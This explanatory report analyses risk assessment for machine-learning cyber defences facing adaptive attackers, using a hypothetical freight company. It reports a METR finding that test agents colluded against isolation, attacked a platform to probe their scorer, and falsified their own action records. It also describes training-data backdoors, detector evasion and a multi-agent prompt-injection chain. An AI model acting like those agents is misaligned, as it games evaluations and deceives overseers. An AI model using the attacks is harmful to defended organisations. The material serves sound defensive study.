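# Characterising the risk of learning-based cyber defences against adaptive adversaries

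## What learning-based cyber defences do and what it means to characterise their risk

A learning-based cyber defence is a security system in which a model fitted to data decides whether something is an attack, what the evidence means, or how to respond. The email spam filter is a familiar example. Engineers give a program many messages that people have already sorted, and the program learns the patterns that separate spam from legitimate mail, so nobody has to write out a full description of spam. Organisations now use models built in much the same way to inspect files and network traffic, and they have begun to use language models to read the resulting alerts. Researchers are developing programs that would also choose the response.

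Learning-based cyber defences are attractive mostly because of the volume of attacks. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) describes defenders who are short of skilled staff and cannot handle the number of new attacks. But a firm that hands decisions to models also takes on the models' mistakes, and attackers can study those mistakes. Before the firm relies on such a system, someone has to characterise its risk, which means stating what can go wrong, how likely it is, how much harm it would do and how uncertain those judgements are.

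### One intrusion, step by step

A hypothetical freight company has 2,000 staff laptops, a server that holds customer contracts and a dispatch system that routes its lorries. Four learned components protect the company. An attacker emails an accounts clerk an invoice containing a malicious program.

The attack first reaches the file detector. A detector is a model that labels files, messages or activity as malicious or benign, and this one checks every file that arrives on a laptop. Its only input is the file (its size, the system functions it calls and the text inside it), and its output is a score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.7 or above, the laptop quarantines the file and raises an alert. Otherwise, the file opens normally and the score goes into a log. The invoice scores 0.4, so the clerk is able to open it, and does. The supplier built the detector by supervised learning, which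 means fitting a model to examples labelled with the right answer, in this case millions of files labelled "malicious" or "benign".

Two rates measure how often a detector gets this right. The true alarm rate is the share of malicious items that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign items that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. Suppose the file detector has a true alarm rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and that 200,000 files reach the company's laptops in a day, 20 of them malicious. The detector then raises about 19 true alarms and 200 false ones. Somebody has to read all of these alarms, and fewer than one in ten is real, even though both rates look excellent.

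That night the program in the invoice starts copying files from the contracts server. The network detector takes in connection records that show which machine contacted which, when, and how much data moved. It uses anomaly detection, which means it fits a model to normal activity and flags whatever departs from it. This needs no examples of attacks, so it can catch new attack methods, but it also flags harmless novelties such as a new backup job. A clerk's laptop has never pulled three gigabytes from the contracts server at two in the morning, so the detector raises an alert with a score, the machine names and the times.

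The alert goes to the language-model analyst, a language model that reads alerts and logs, then summarises, classifies or recommends action. It also receives the file detector's log entry for that laptop (0.4, no alarm) and a few hundred lines of system log, including file names and commands, some of which the attacker chose. The analyst has to reconcile a reassuring file score with very odd traffic. It writes a short account of events that connects the invoice to the copying, gives the verdict "malicious" (rather than "benign" or "unsure") and recommends cutting the laptop off.

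The response agent, a program that chooses defensive actions, makes the final choice using the analyst's verdict and a table of each machine's state. It can do nothing, block an outside address, isolate a machine or restore one from a clean copy. Oesch and colleagues list much the same actions in the environments where researchers train such agents. They argue for giving an agent alerts from existing detectors instead of raw logs, because the detectors already analyse those logs and probably do it better than the agent would. The agent learned its policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. Here the reward falls for every hour that an intruder holds a machine and for every hour that a machine the staff need is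 offline. The agent isolates the laptop and leaves the contracts server running.

Each month the company retrains both detectors, using the analyst's verdicts as labels. It adds the invoice to the file detector's training data as a malicious example, so close copies should score higher next month. It leaves that night's traffic out of the data that define "normal" for the network detector. If the analyst's verdict had been "benign", the same routine would have taught both detectors to let the next such attack through. Continual retraining is common practice. Oesch and colleagues note that security products based on deep neural networks already train on new data as it arrives, to cope with drift, the change over time in the data a model receives.

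### Risk and the usual way of assessing it

Risk combines likelihood with loss. The simplest measure is expected annual loss, which multiplies the expected number of each kind of event per year by its average cost and adds up the results. If the freight company has a 4% chance each year of a ransomware attack that would cost £5 million, the expected loss is £200,000 a year. A hundred minor laptop infections a year at £2,000 each give the same figure. But the company can budget for the infections, while the ransomware attack might close it, so a risk characterisation should report the spread of possible losses as well as the average. It should also show whoever approves the budget how uncertain the inputs are. If the 4% could plausibly be anything from 1% to 10%, the expected loss from ransomware is between £50,000 and £500,000 a year.

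Some losses occur without an attacker. If the response agent wrongly isolates the dispatch system twice a year, and each stoppage costs £50,000 in late deliveries, the defence adds £100,000 a year to the company's expected loss.

People often confuse risk characterisation with listing threats or choosing controls. A list such as "phishing, ransomware, tampering with training data" may be accurate and complete, but without likelihoods or losses it gives no reason to worry about one item more than another. Controls are measures that reduce a risk, such as backups or a second approval before a server goes offline. Choosing them depends on budgets and on how much risk the owners will tolerate, so two companies could accept the same characterisation and reasonably choose different controls.

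Most organisations already have an assessment procedure, usually older than any learned component they own. The names and paperwork differ, but the order of the steps is fairly constant. The assessor first lists what the company owns (the laptops, the contracts server, the dispatch system and now four learned components) and what each item is worth to it. The assessor next lists the vulnerabilities, or weaknesses, in each item. For instance, clerks open attachments, and the contracts server accepts any staff password. Then the assessor records the controls against intruders and how well each one works, often using the supplier's test results. For example, the file detector might stop 95% of malicious files, and the network detector might catch 80% of the intrusions that get past it.

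Likelihood follows from these figures. Suppose 40 of the malicious attachments that arrive each year come from intruders who are able to go on and steal contracts. Then

40 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.4

intrusions a year should escape both detectors, or two every five years. The last step is impact. At £600,000 for each theft, in legal costs and lost customers, the expected loss is £240,000 a year. Many assessors use words or scores from one to five in place of figures and plot each risk on a coloured grid, but the reasoning underneath is the same.

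This procedure is useful because it is cheap, requires someone to list what the company owns, and will probably reveal the weak password rule on the contracts server, which may matter more than anything about the models. But the multiplication is valid only if attacks that evade the file detector are no harder than usual for the network detector to catch, and if next year's intruders behave like those in the suppliers' tests.

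### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive adversary is an attacker who changes method in response to what the defence does or is known to do. Drivers do something similar when they brake before a speed camera they know about and accelerate once they are past it. The camera measures their speed correctly, but its records are poor evidence of how fast people drive on that road. The conventional procedure handles floods and disk failures well, but these do not change in response to defences.

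In the freight company's case, the intruder might buy a copy of the same file detector and keep editing the invoice until it scores below 0.7. The supplier's 95% figure would still be correct for the files in the supplier's test, but it would not apply to this invoice or to the next one from the same source.

Adaptation used to take a skilled person's time, which limited how much of it a defender had to expect. AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a task over many steps, have reduced the human time it takes, and they now carry out intrusions themselves. On 7 July 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had "not yet seen fully autonomous attacks" across a whole intrusion in real-world systems, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge*. Four days later, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking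 skill began an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents also developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which matters for any defence that relies on a language model to read logs. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small in scale.

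Criminals and states have since taken up similar tools. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that, as late as September, software makers were issuing patches at a record rate but attacks had not risen to match. By 24 November the NCSC had observed "a marked rise", Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agency says the new attack software works faster than people do, searches exhaustively, learns immediately from its failures and costs little to run. It also considers the software noisy and so easy to detect, at least until its makers start to care about stealth, and it has seen no new kinds of weakness under attack. A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that progress in the most capable models changes the risk calculation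 for every organisation.

### What is in use in late 2026

The parts of the running example are at very different stages of adoption. Commercial products for email, laptops and networks have routinely included learned detectors for years. Language-model assistants for security staff are newer; Microsoft's Security Copilot, for example, has been on general sale since 2024.

Governments are trying out language models too. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides the defensive uses of AI into hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), two pilots in British government helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities and to detect possible threats, and ministers are extending the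 programme. The vulnerability count reflects hardening, so it gives an assessor almost no information about how often a model misreads an alert.

Learned response policies remain a research subject. When Oesch and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, such autonomous agents were "still not used in practice", partly because training takes thousands, sometimes millions, of rounds, and each round starts by returning the network to a known state. A network in use can't be repeatedly reset like this, so the agents learn in simulators or on purpose-built test networks. A policy that does well there may fail where attacks are harder to spot. Commercial products do include automatic response, but much of it follows rules that people wrote in advance.

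The NCSC was cautious in the autumn of 2026. Martin reported that Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, thought ideas about autonomous defence were not yet mature enough to rely on. Chismon's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) starts from a security researcher's maxim that the problems of attack are technical and the problems of defence are political. For example, an intruder has to get an exploit working, while the freight company has to get its dispatch manager to agree that a program may switch off the dispatch system at night.

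The same agency is nonetheless planning a much more ambitious system than the running example. Cyber Shield, a joint project with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, would use "red" agents to look for weaknesses and "blue" agents to defend against attacks in many organisations at once. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* dates the first public mention to April 2026 and describes agents that would work within limits set by their owners, government bodies or regulators, and would not necessarily need a person to step in. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists requirements that include sharing information between organisations in real time and automatically blocking malicious domains across the country. This changes the loss side of the risk calculation, because a false alarm that puts one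 of the freight company's laptops out of use for a morning could, in a national blocking system, cut off a legitimate service for everyone who takes part.

GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, wants the capability to be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The NCSC expects "significant delivery challenges". Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at the security firm CybaVerse, told Computer Weekly that most organisations suffering breaches today are failing at basics such as passwords and configuration, and that an AI agent would often not flag these failings.

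In October, HM Treasury announced £60 million for Cyber Shield, including a £25 million fund for British companies, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It also promised to scope a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out agentic security products. It gave no deployment date and, as Stan pointed out in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026), did not say how far the tools will act without human oversight.

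## Deciding whether the parts can be assessed separately

The freight company's estimate of 0.4 undetected intrusions a year came from multiplying one supplier's test result by another's. Engineers often assess parts separately and combine the results, and they are often right to. They can find the weight of a lorry by weighing its parts and adding up the results, because an axle weighs the same on the scales as it does under the lorry. Whether a detector can also be assessed separately depends on a few conditions, most of which the assessor can check before paying for any tests.

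### Conditions for adding up the parts

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a manual on analysing hazards in engineered systems, list what has to be true. Each component must operate independently and behave the same alone as it does in the whole. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and the assessor must be able to examine interactions in pairs and then combine them. For a network under attack, these requirements can be adapted as follows:

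- Each component behaves in use as it did in its test, and will go on doing so until the next assessment.
- The assessor knows what each component receives from the others and what it passes on.
- The assessor knows how often components fail on the same attack.
- The number and mix of attacks do not depend on the defence.

The parts can be assessed separately even if their failures depend on one another, as long as the assessor knows how. The network detector's supplier has never seen this company's file detector, so the network detector's miss rate of 0.20 is probably for intrusions in general. If the rate were 0.50 on intrusions that the file detector missed, one intrusion a year would escape both detectors instead of 0.4.

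The condition about attacks is easiest to see in the standard formula. Farooq and Zhu (2026), in *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, define the expected loss under a defence policy π in a way that amounts to

E[L(π)] = Σ p(q) × L(q, π)

where q runs over scenarios such as a jammed radio link or an exploited software flaw, p(q) is the probability of each scenario, and L(q, π) is the loss it causes under that policy. Changing the defence changes the losses but leaves the probabilities alone. For attackers who plan, Farooq and Zhu replace the fixed probabilities with a second policy, which the attacker chooses.

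### How learned components strain the conditions

An engineer can read the list of connections a firewall blocks, but a learned detector has no such list because its behaviour depends on the data that trained it. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. The classifier would do well on any test drawn from the same photographs, but badly on a husky in the snow. Further training can also invalidate earlier test results. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) points out that there is no guarantee a model will still make the same predictions on old data after training on new data.

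It is also harder to know what passes between components, because an interface specification doesn't describe everything that matters about a model's output. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a system for self-driving cars. One model estimated distances by comparing images from two cameras, and other models used its output to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the first model with one whose average error was lower (1.21 against 1.28), then retrained the detectors to suit it. But one car detector's average precision, a score out of 100 for finding cars without raising false alarms, fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The new model was better on nearby objects but worse on distant ones, and most of the cars were distant.

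One of the pedestrian detectors did worse still. Its score fell from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new distance estimates were better. The detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had probably become noisier, and this seems to have distorted what it learned about how pedestrians look. When the researchers trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the better distance model improved detection.

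The freight company could have the same trouble if a supplier shipped a file detector with fewer errors overall but less reliable mid-range scores. The language-model analyst had learned to use scores such as 0.4, so its verdicts would get worse. Wu and colleagues' experiment had no attacker, and outputs passed in only one direction, whereas the company's system feeds the analyst's verdicts back to the detectors as training labels. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026) notes that attacks on learned systems need not break any rule of syntax or protocol, so checking the format of what passes between components would not reveal an attack on this loop.

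The loop also makes failures depend on one another in ways that change from month to month, since one wrong verdict can mislead both detectors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar problem for firms that use models to write, defend and test their software. One poisoned training corpus can corrupt the code, the defender's baseline for normal activity and the coverage of the tests at once. Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might expect because, as Hoffman notes, an input that deceives one model will often deceive others trained for the same task, and differently trained models may pick up the same misleading pattern.

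### When attackers change route

The condition that attacks don't react to the defence can fail even if every component is simple and every test is accurate. Suppose that intruders can reach the contracts server by route 1, a malicious attachment, or by route 2, a stolen password. In the past 80% of attacks took route 1, which succeeded 30% of the time, and 20% took route 2, which succeeded 20% of the time. The average success rate was

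0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.28.

The company then buys a better file detector, which cuts success on route 1 to 0.05. If attackers carry on as before, the average falls to

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08.

If they all move to route 2, it is 0.20. Out of 100 attacks a year, 20 would succeed instead of the 8 the company expected from the assessment. The supplier's figure for the detector is correct in both cases. The detector still helps, but it prevents less than a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, when the company expected it to prevent more than two thirds.

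The switch also changes what the company should buy next. Suppose it could either close route 1 or halve the success rate on route 2. With the old mix of attacks, closing route 1 looks better because it lowers the average by 0.04, compared with 0.02 for the other option. If the attackers have already moved to route 2, closing route 1 leaves the average unchanged, while halving the success rate on route 2 lowers it by 0.10.

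Real attackers would probably fall between 0.08 and 0.20. There is a hint of this in the historical figures, where one attack in five used route 2 even when route 1 worked more often. Some attackers may have already had stolen passwords, or lacked skill with malware. *Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2024) groups attackers who depart from the ideal into those who look only at the immediate payoff, those who make errors, and mixed populations of novices, skilled criminals and automated bots. It also suggests calculating risk for the worst plausible mix. If the company believes that at least a tenth of attackers will keep using attachments whatever happens, the worst average is 0.185.

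Even 0.20 is an upper limit only if attackers are limited to these two routes and these success rates. They might find a third route or learn to disguise attachments from the new detector. They might also attack more often. At a success rate of 0.20, 140 attacks a year would produce 28 successes, as many as before the purchase.

The same applies outside machine learning. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) describe an example with two possible attacks, A and B, which have a 30% and a 60% chance of success. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting the deaths at either to 200,000. An analyst using conventional methods would predict attack B and spend the whole budget on protecting its target.

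But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Protecting only B now saves an expected 540,000 lives, and splitting the budget saves 576,000. The defender estimated the 30% and 60% accurately but did not account for what the attacker would learn before acting. An intruder who tests an invoice against a bought copy of the file detector is likewise learning whether an attack will work before launching it.

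Brown and Cox were answering Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), who had defended conventional methods in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* after a National Research Council committee objected that terrorists adapt. Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability, whether of terrorism or an earthquake, depends on what the assessor currently knows. An assessor can indeed always put a probability on attackers switching, but that probability has to change whenever the defence does, so the assessor needs a model of the attacker's choice. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) provides one by working out, for each set of controls, which attack would look best to an attacker who has seen them. Because the defender is unsure of the attacker's aims and beliefs, the result is a separate set of probabilities for each defence the company might buy.

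### Accuracy against robustness

Attackers can also change tactics within a single route, and Hoffman's main argument for CSET concerns a choice that encourages this, between making a detector accurate and making it robust. A detector is accurate if it classifies ordinary cases correctly, and robust if it still does so when someone is trying to deceive it. Hoffman argues that defenders often have to give up some of one to get more of the other, because the patterns that make a model easy to fool are frequently useful. For example, a classifier that ignores snow is harder to trick but worse at recognising wolves.

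In security, both kinds of error let attackers in. Hoffman cites work on detecting traffic between malware and the servers that control it, where training a model on disguised traffic can make it worse at detecting undisguised traffic. In another case, researchers reverse-engineered a highly accurate commercial antivirus engine and found that it strongly associated certain strings of characters with harmless files. When they attached those strings to malware, the engine let it through.

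Suppose a company is choosing between two malware detectors. Detector A misses 1% of ordinary malware and 90% of disguised malware, while detector B misses 5% and 30%. If 1% of malware is disguised, A misses about 2% overall and B about 5%, so the company should buy A. If 20% is disguised, A misses about 19% and B 10%. B becomes the better choice once about 6% of malware is disguised. But the company can't rely on the current share, because buying A gives attackers a reason to disguise more of their malware. It therefore has to assess the detectors and the attackers' response together.

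Hoffman expects persistent attackers to exploit whichever trade-off the defender has made. They can probe a detector repeatedly and learn from one another's successes against similar products. They also produce the malicious examples that the detector learns from. The supplier, rather than the customer, may choose the trade-off. A supplier whose clients mostly face opportunistic criminals may tune its product for those clients and leave a government network open to a targeted attack.

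However, Hoffman also reports that suppliers who use a model in a limited role, alongside other tools, generally don't regard attacks on it as a serious threat. Malware that fools a model may stop working in the process, or be detected when the defender runs it in a sandbox, an isolated machine for watching what a program does. This position is reasonable, but it is a claim about the whole system, so testing the model alone can't support it. The evidence for the trade-off in security is also thin. Hoffman acknowledged in 2021 that studies of security applications made up a tiny fraction of research on robustness.

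CSET's other work doesn't suggest that learned defences are a mistake. In a 2021 CSET study, Musser and Garriott expected machine learning to bring defenders incremental gains while making some strategies more appealing to attackers. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that the question of whether AI will favour attack or defence has no single answer, because both sides have too many different goals.

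### Whether conventional security was ever separable

Older defences also interact. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when Washington state's car ferries stopped running because rental cars would not start on arrival. The rental company had fitted anti-theft devices that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The devices worked as designed, but the ferries' movement triggered them. People can cause similar surprises, such as when a firewall blocks a file-sharing site and staff start sending contracts through their personal email accounts.

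Attackers were adapting to defences before machine learning came into use. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that people have been trying to evade spam filters for decades. Their report came out of a July 2022 workshop where specialists in security, machine learning and law discussed whether existing procedures could handle flaws in AI systems. Most thought they could, with extensions, and the participants saw no need for a separate set of processes. According to a footnote in the report, flaws in deep learning models are not "different in kind from other types of vulnerabilities".

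More recent work has begun to supply the extensions. Crichton, Reddy and colleagues (2025), writing for CSET, condensed more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports into one framework that adds guidance on AI to existing safety and security practice. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that security threat modelling is poorly suited to measuring the harm an AI system might do. It recommends starting from safety engineering instead, which can treat an attack as one kind of hazard among others. This would suit the freight company, whose response agent can halt the lorries even when there is no attacker.

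The first argument for a difference in kind is that flaws in learned models are hard to repair. Hoffman's earlier CSET study, *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (2021), argues that these flaws "cannot simply be patched", because they come from the way a model draws conclusions from data. Hardening a model against one deception may open it to another, and researchers had found no defence against all of them. Musser and colleagues accept much of this, agreeing that a repair may require expensive retraining, make the model worse at its ordinary work, or be impossible. They add that a flaw may exist in one month's version of a model and not the next, and that it can be hard to say what counts as a flaw at all. For example, someone who wears sunglasses in front of a facial recognition camera may be attacking it or may be wearing them because of the sun.

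*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) goes further and argues that AI systems "differ fundamentally from traditional software systems", because the servers, the tools, the agent's behaviour and the underlying model each need a different kind of evidence. That seems a weak reason, since traditional security also needs different kinds of evidence. For example, a company inspects its firewall's settings and tests its staff with fake phishing emails.

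Other writers say the difference lies in the interactions between AI systems. Darius and colleagues study emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of a whole system that nobody could deduce by examining its components one by one. In one of their scenarios, AI agents that trade electricity in a smart grid begin to follow one another, and prices become unstable. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical electricity company whose AI assistant looks things up in manuals and incident records. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching operation. A hurried operator accepts it, and other tools reuse the same bad information. Thapa and colleagues argue that labels such as "data poisoning" describe parts of this scenario but don't explain how it became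 a failure of the whole system.

Both accounts use invented scenarios, so they show that such failures are conceivable but not how often to expect them. The ferry example also suggests that emergent failure is much older than machine learning. Darius and colleagues use "systemic risk" to mean harm to a large part of society. Four models in a freight company are unlikely to cause that, but a national blocking system such as Cyber Shield might. Thapa and colleagues add that otherwise unconnected organisations may fail together because they share a model or a data source.

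Most of these differences are of degree. Learned components interact more, and their interactions are harder to see in a diagram. Attackers adapt faster now that software can do much of the work, and CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* warns that the newest models leave little time to fix weak defences. Shared suppliers were already a common point of failure when they supplied operating systems. Flaws without a patch are not new either, since no patch has ever been able to stop staff from falling for phishing.

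Some learned defences differ in kind from earlier software because they rewrite their own rules using material that attackers send them. Antivirus companies have always studied attackers' files, but when a person wrote the resulting rule, another person could read it and remove it. With automatic retraining, an attacker can change the defence's later decisions by sending it material to examine, without breaking into anything, and the change may affect several components at once. Human analysts have a similar weakness, since enough false alarms will teach them to ignore an alarm. Attackers can't alter a detector this way if it is never retrained, and existing frameworks should suit such a detector fairly well once they allow for attackers who change route.

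### A test for each part

An assessor can ask four questions about any part of a system.

1. Will it behave in use as it did in the test, and keep doing so until the next assessment?
2. Would it receive the same inputs if the company replaced every other component?
3. Has anyone measured how it performs on the attacks that the other defences miss?
4. Would attackers who knew about it go on using the same methods in the same proportions?

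If every answer is yes, the assessor may assess the part alone. For example, the risk of a disk wearing out in the contracts server can be assessed alone, because the disk wears at much the same rate whatever the detectors do, and no attacker is involved. If any answer is no, the assessor should enlarge the unit under test to include whatever caused the problem, then ask the questions again.

Whether a part can be assessed separately can depend on what the company wants to know. Between retrainings, the company can measure the file detector's true alarm rate on a given set of files by testing that detector alone. A bad result is reason enough to reject the detector. But this test can't show how far the detector reduces the risk of contract theft, because that also depends on what the network detector catches and where the attackers go next. The analyst reads the output of both detectors,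 so the company should test the analyst with both running. The response agent acts on the analyst's verdict, so the same test should include it. Over any period longer than a month, retraining links all four parts, so the company should assess them together.

A company can also change its system so that more of the answers are yes. Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for an AI system with deliberately limited permissions, connections and consequences, along with human approval for some actions and a way to undo them. Suppose a simple program, separate from the models, lets the response agent isolate at most ten laptops at a time and never the dispatch system. Wrongful isolation then can't put more than ten laptops out of use at once, however badly the upstream models perform, and an assessor can test the limiting program by itself. But the limit does nothing about intrusions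 that the agent fails to stop, and in a fast-moving attack it could keep the agent from isolating an eleventh infected laptop.

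## Mapping the system and stating what the attacker can do

An assessor who plans to test several parts together needs to know what connects them. The freight company might describe its defence as four models, but a short script also copies the analyst's verdicts into the training data each month. If the diagram omits the script, nobody will think to test how a wrong verdict affects the next month's detectors. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* says that most real-world failures of high-risk AI systems begin in the software that connects the parts rather than in the model. RAND gives no figures, but the claim is a good reason to include the connecting software on the map.

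### Drawing the map

The assessor can build the map in five steps:

1. List every component, learned or ordinary, that handles information the defence uses.
2. Draw an arrow for everything that passes between components, and label it with its content ("score from 0 to 1", "isolate this laptop").
3. Mark the inputs that an outsider can influence.
4. Mark every path by which the system's own outputs reach its training data.
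5. Record who can override each decision, and how quickly.

For the freight company, the result might look like this:

| Component | Receives | Sends | What an outsider can influence | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File detector | Files arriving on laptops | Score; quarantine order at 0.7 or above | The whole file | Help desk, in office hours |
| Network detector | Connection records | Alert with score, machine names and times | Traffic from any machine an intruder controls | Security staff, who can dismiss an alert |
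| System log (ordinary) | Events from every machine | Log lines to the analyst | File names and commands | Nobody |
| Language-model analyst | Alerts, file scores, log lines | Verdict to the response agent and the retraining script | Text in the log lines | Security staff, if they reopen the alert |
| Machine-state table (ordinary) | Reports from every machine | Each machine's state to the response agent | Reports from a machine an intruder controls | Security staff |
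| Response agent | Verdicts and machine states | Orders to block, isolate or restore | Both inputs, indirectly | Duty manager, by phone |
| Retraining script (ordinary) | Verdicts, files, traffic | New versions of both detectors | Files and traffic that enter the training data | The engineer who runs it |

The last column often makes the system look safer than it is. For example, security staff can reopen an alert that the analyst has closed, but they have no reason to look at it, and at night they are asleep.

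Leveson and Thomas sort the arrows into control actions, feedback and other information. A control action is a decision that one part makes about another in pursuit of a goal, while feedback is information the decision-maker receives about the state of whatever it controls. The analyst's verdict is hard to classify. It is officially information for the response agent, but if the agent isolates every machine that the analyst calls malicious, the verdict is in effect a control action. Leveson and Thomas don't think mislabelling an arrow matters much, because an assessor who labels a control action as feedback will usually find the same problems one step later. They also advise starting with a simple diagram and adding detail where the analysis needs it.

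### Starting from the assets

Two public catalogues describe known attacks on learned systems. MITRE ATLAS arranges techniques by their place in an attack, from reconnaissance to impact. A taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks by the stage of learning they affect and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An assessor can take an attack from either catalogue and ask whether each of its steps would work on the mapped system.

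Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, object that this means analysing the whole product again for every new attack, and that it requires a view inside components that suppliers keep closed. They propose starting from the assets, the things an attacker would want to read, change or withhold. They name eight types: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, training and design settings, validation criteria, and validation results.

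The assessor records what an attacker might be able to do to each asset. "Read" and "write" are too coarse, so Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use four grades of each, plus the ability to withhold the asset. The weakest grade of writing is "contribute", which means adding data to an asset without being able to read it. For a bought component, the assessor writes down an assumption and the reason for it, such as the supplier's reputation. A separate list gives the minimum capabilities each known attack needs, and a program can compare the two lists. When researchers publish a new attack, the assessor adds one entry and runs the comparison again.

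A backdoor is a pattern that an attacker plants in training data so that the model later treats anything carrying it as harmless. The attacker must be able to add to the training data and make limited changes to the inputs. Anyone who can email the freight company may be able to do both. The attacker sends harmless files that carry the pattern and look odd enough to reach the analyst. The analyst correctly calls them benign, the script adds them to the training data, and next month's file detector may learn to associate the pattern with harmless files. Measuring the analyst's accuracy would not reveal the attack, because every verdict is correct.

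This method is good at finding such indirect access. But it lists feasible attacks without estimating their likelihoods or losses, and it can only match attacks that someone has already described. The published matching procedure also checks each requirement against a single list that pools the capabilities of all attackers. An attack that requires two capabilities could look feasible because an outsider has one and a disloyal employee has the other, even though neither could carry it out alone. To avoid this, the assessor should keep a separate list for each type of attacker.

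### Tracing routes with attack graphs

An attack graph shows how one successful step makes the next one possible. MulVAL, a widely used open-source program, builds such graphs from facts and rules. A fact might be that a web server has a known flaw. A rule states what an attacker gains, such as control of that server, when certain facts hold. That gain can satisfy a condition in another rule. MulVAL finds every route to the attacker's goal that the rules allow.

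*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman et al., 2021) extended MulVAL because MulVAL treated a model's training data like any other file. The paper added rules under which an attacker who changes that file can also change the model's decisions on another machine.

Their example network has a public prediction service, a web server and a database of training data, and it deploys a newly trained model every hour. The attacker wants the model to misclassify a particular input. One route is to query the prediction service repeatedly, adjusting the input until the model gets it wrong. Another is to break into the web server, use it to tamper with the database, and so poison the model. Bitton and colleagues score each route by multiplying the chance that every step succeeds by the impact:

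- Querying: 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.20
- Poisoning: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.10

The scores suggest dealing with querying first, even though poisoning has twice the impact, because poisoning requires two break-ins.

The freight company's attacker can skip both break-ins, because the company trains its detector on files that arrive by email. The attacker still needs the analyst to label those files suitably, but that is likely with the harmless files in the backdoor example. If the other figures stay the same, the score for poisoning rises to 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.23, slightly above the score for querying. Leaving the retraining script off the map could therefore lead the company to fix the wrong thing first.

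These scores are too rough to reliably distinguish 0.23 from 0.20. The probabilities are fixed values for broad grades of difficulty or performance, and nobody measured them on this network. Multiplying them also assumes that the steps succeed independently, which is the same problem as with the suppliers' miss rates.

Attack graphs can also cover language models. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to systems in which several language-model agents pass work to one another. In one of its cases, an attacker inserts an instruction into a request for a trip to Palermo. The first agent passes the instruction on, the next follows it to a malicious website, and the last writes an itinerary that sends the traveller to a place the attacker chose. The freight company's analyst and response agent form a similar chain.

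However, a graph contains only the weaknesses and rules that someone has entered. Gandhi and colleagues' database had 44 records covering 37 versions of language models. If the graph shows no route through the freight company's analyst, the analyst may be secure, or its version may be missing from the database. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) uses AI to draft rules from descriptions in ordinary language and examines whether the resulting graphs contain valid routes. This could save a lot of work, but any error in a rule would carry over into the graph.

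The rules also make it awkward to represent a defender who acts, because they can only add to what the attacker controls. When the response agent isolates a laptop, the assessor has to change the facts and rebuild the graph.

### Comparing a learned part with the ordinary part it replaced

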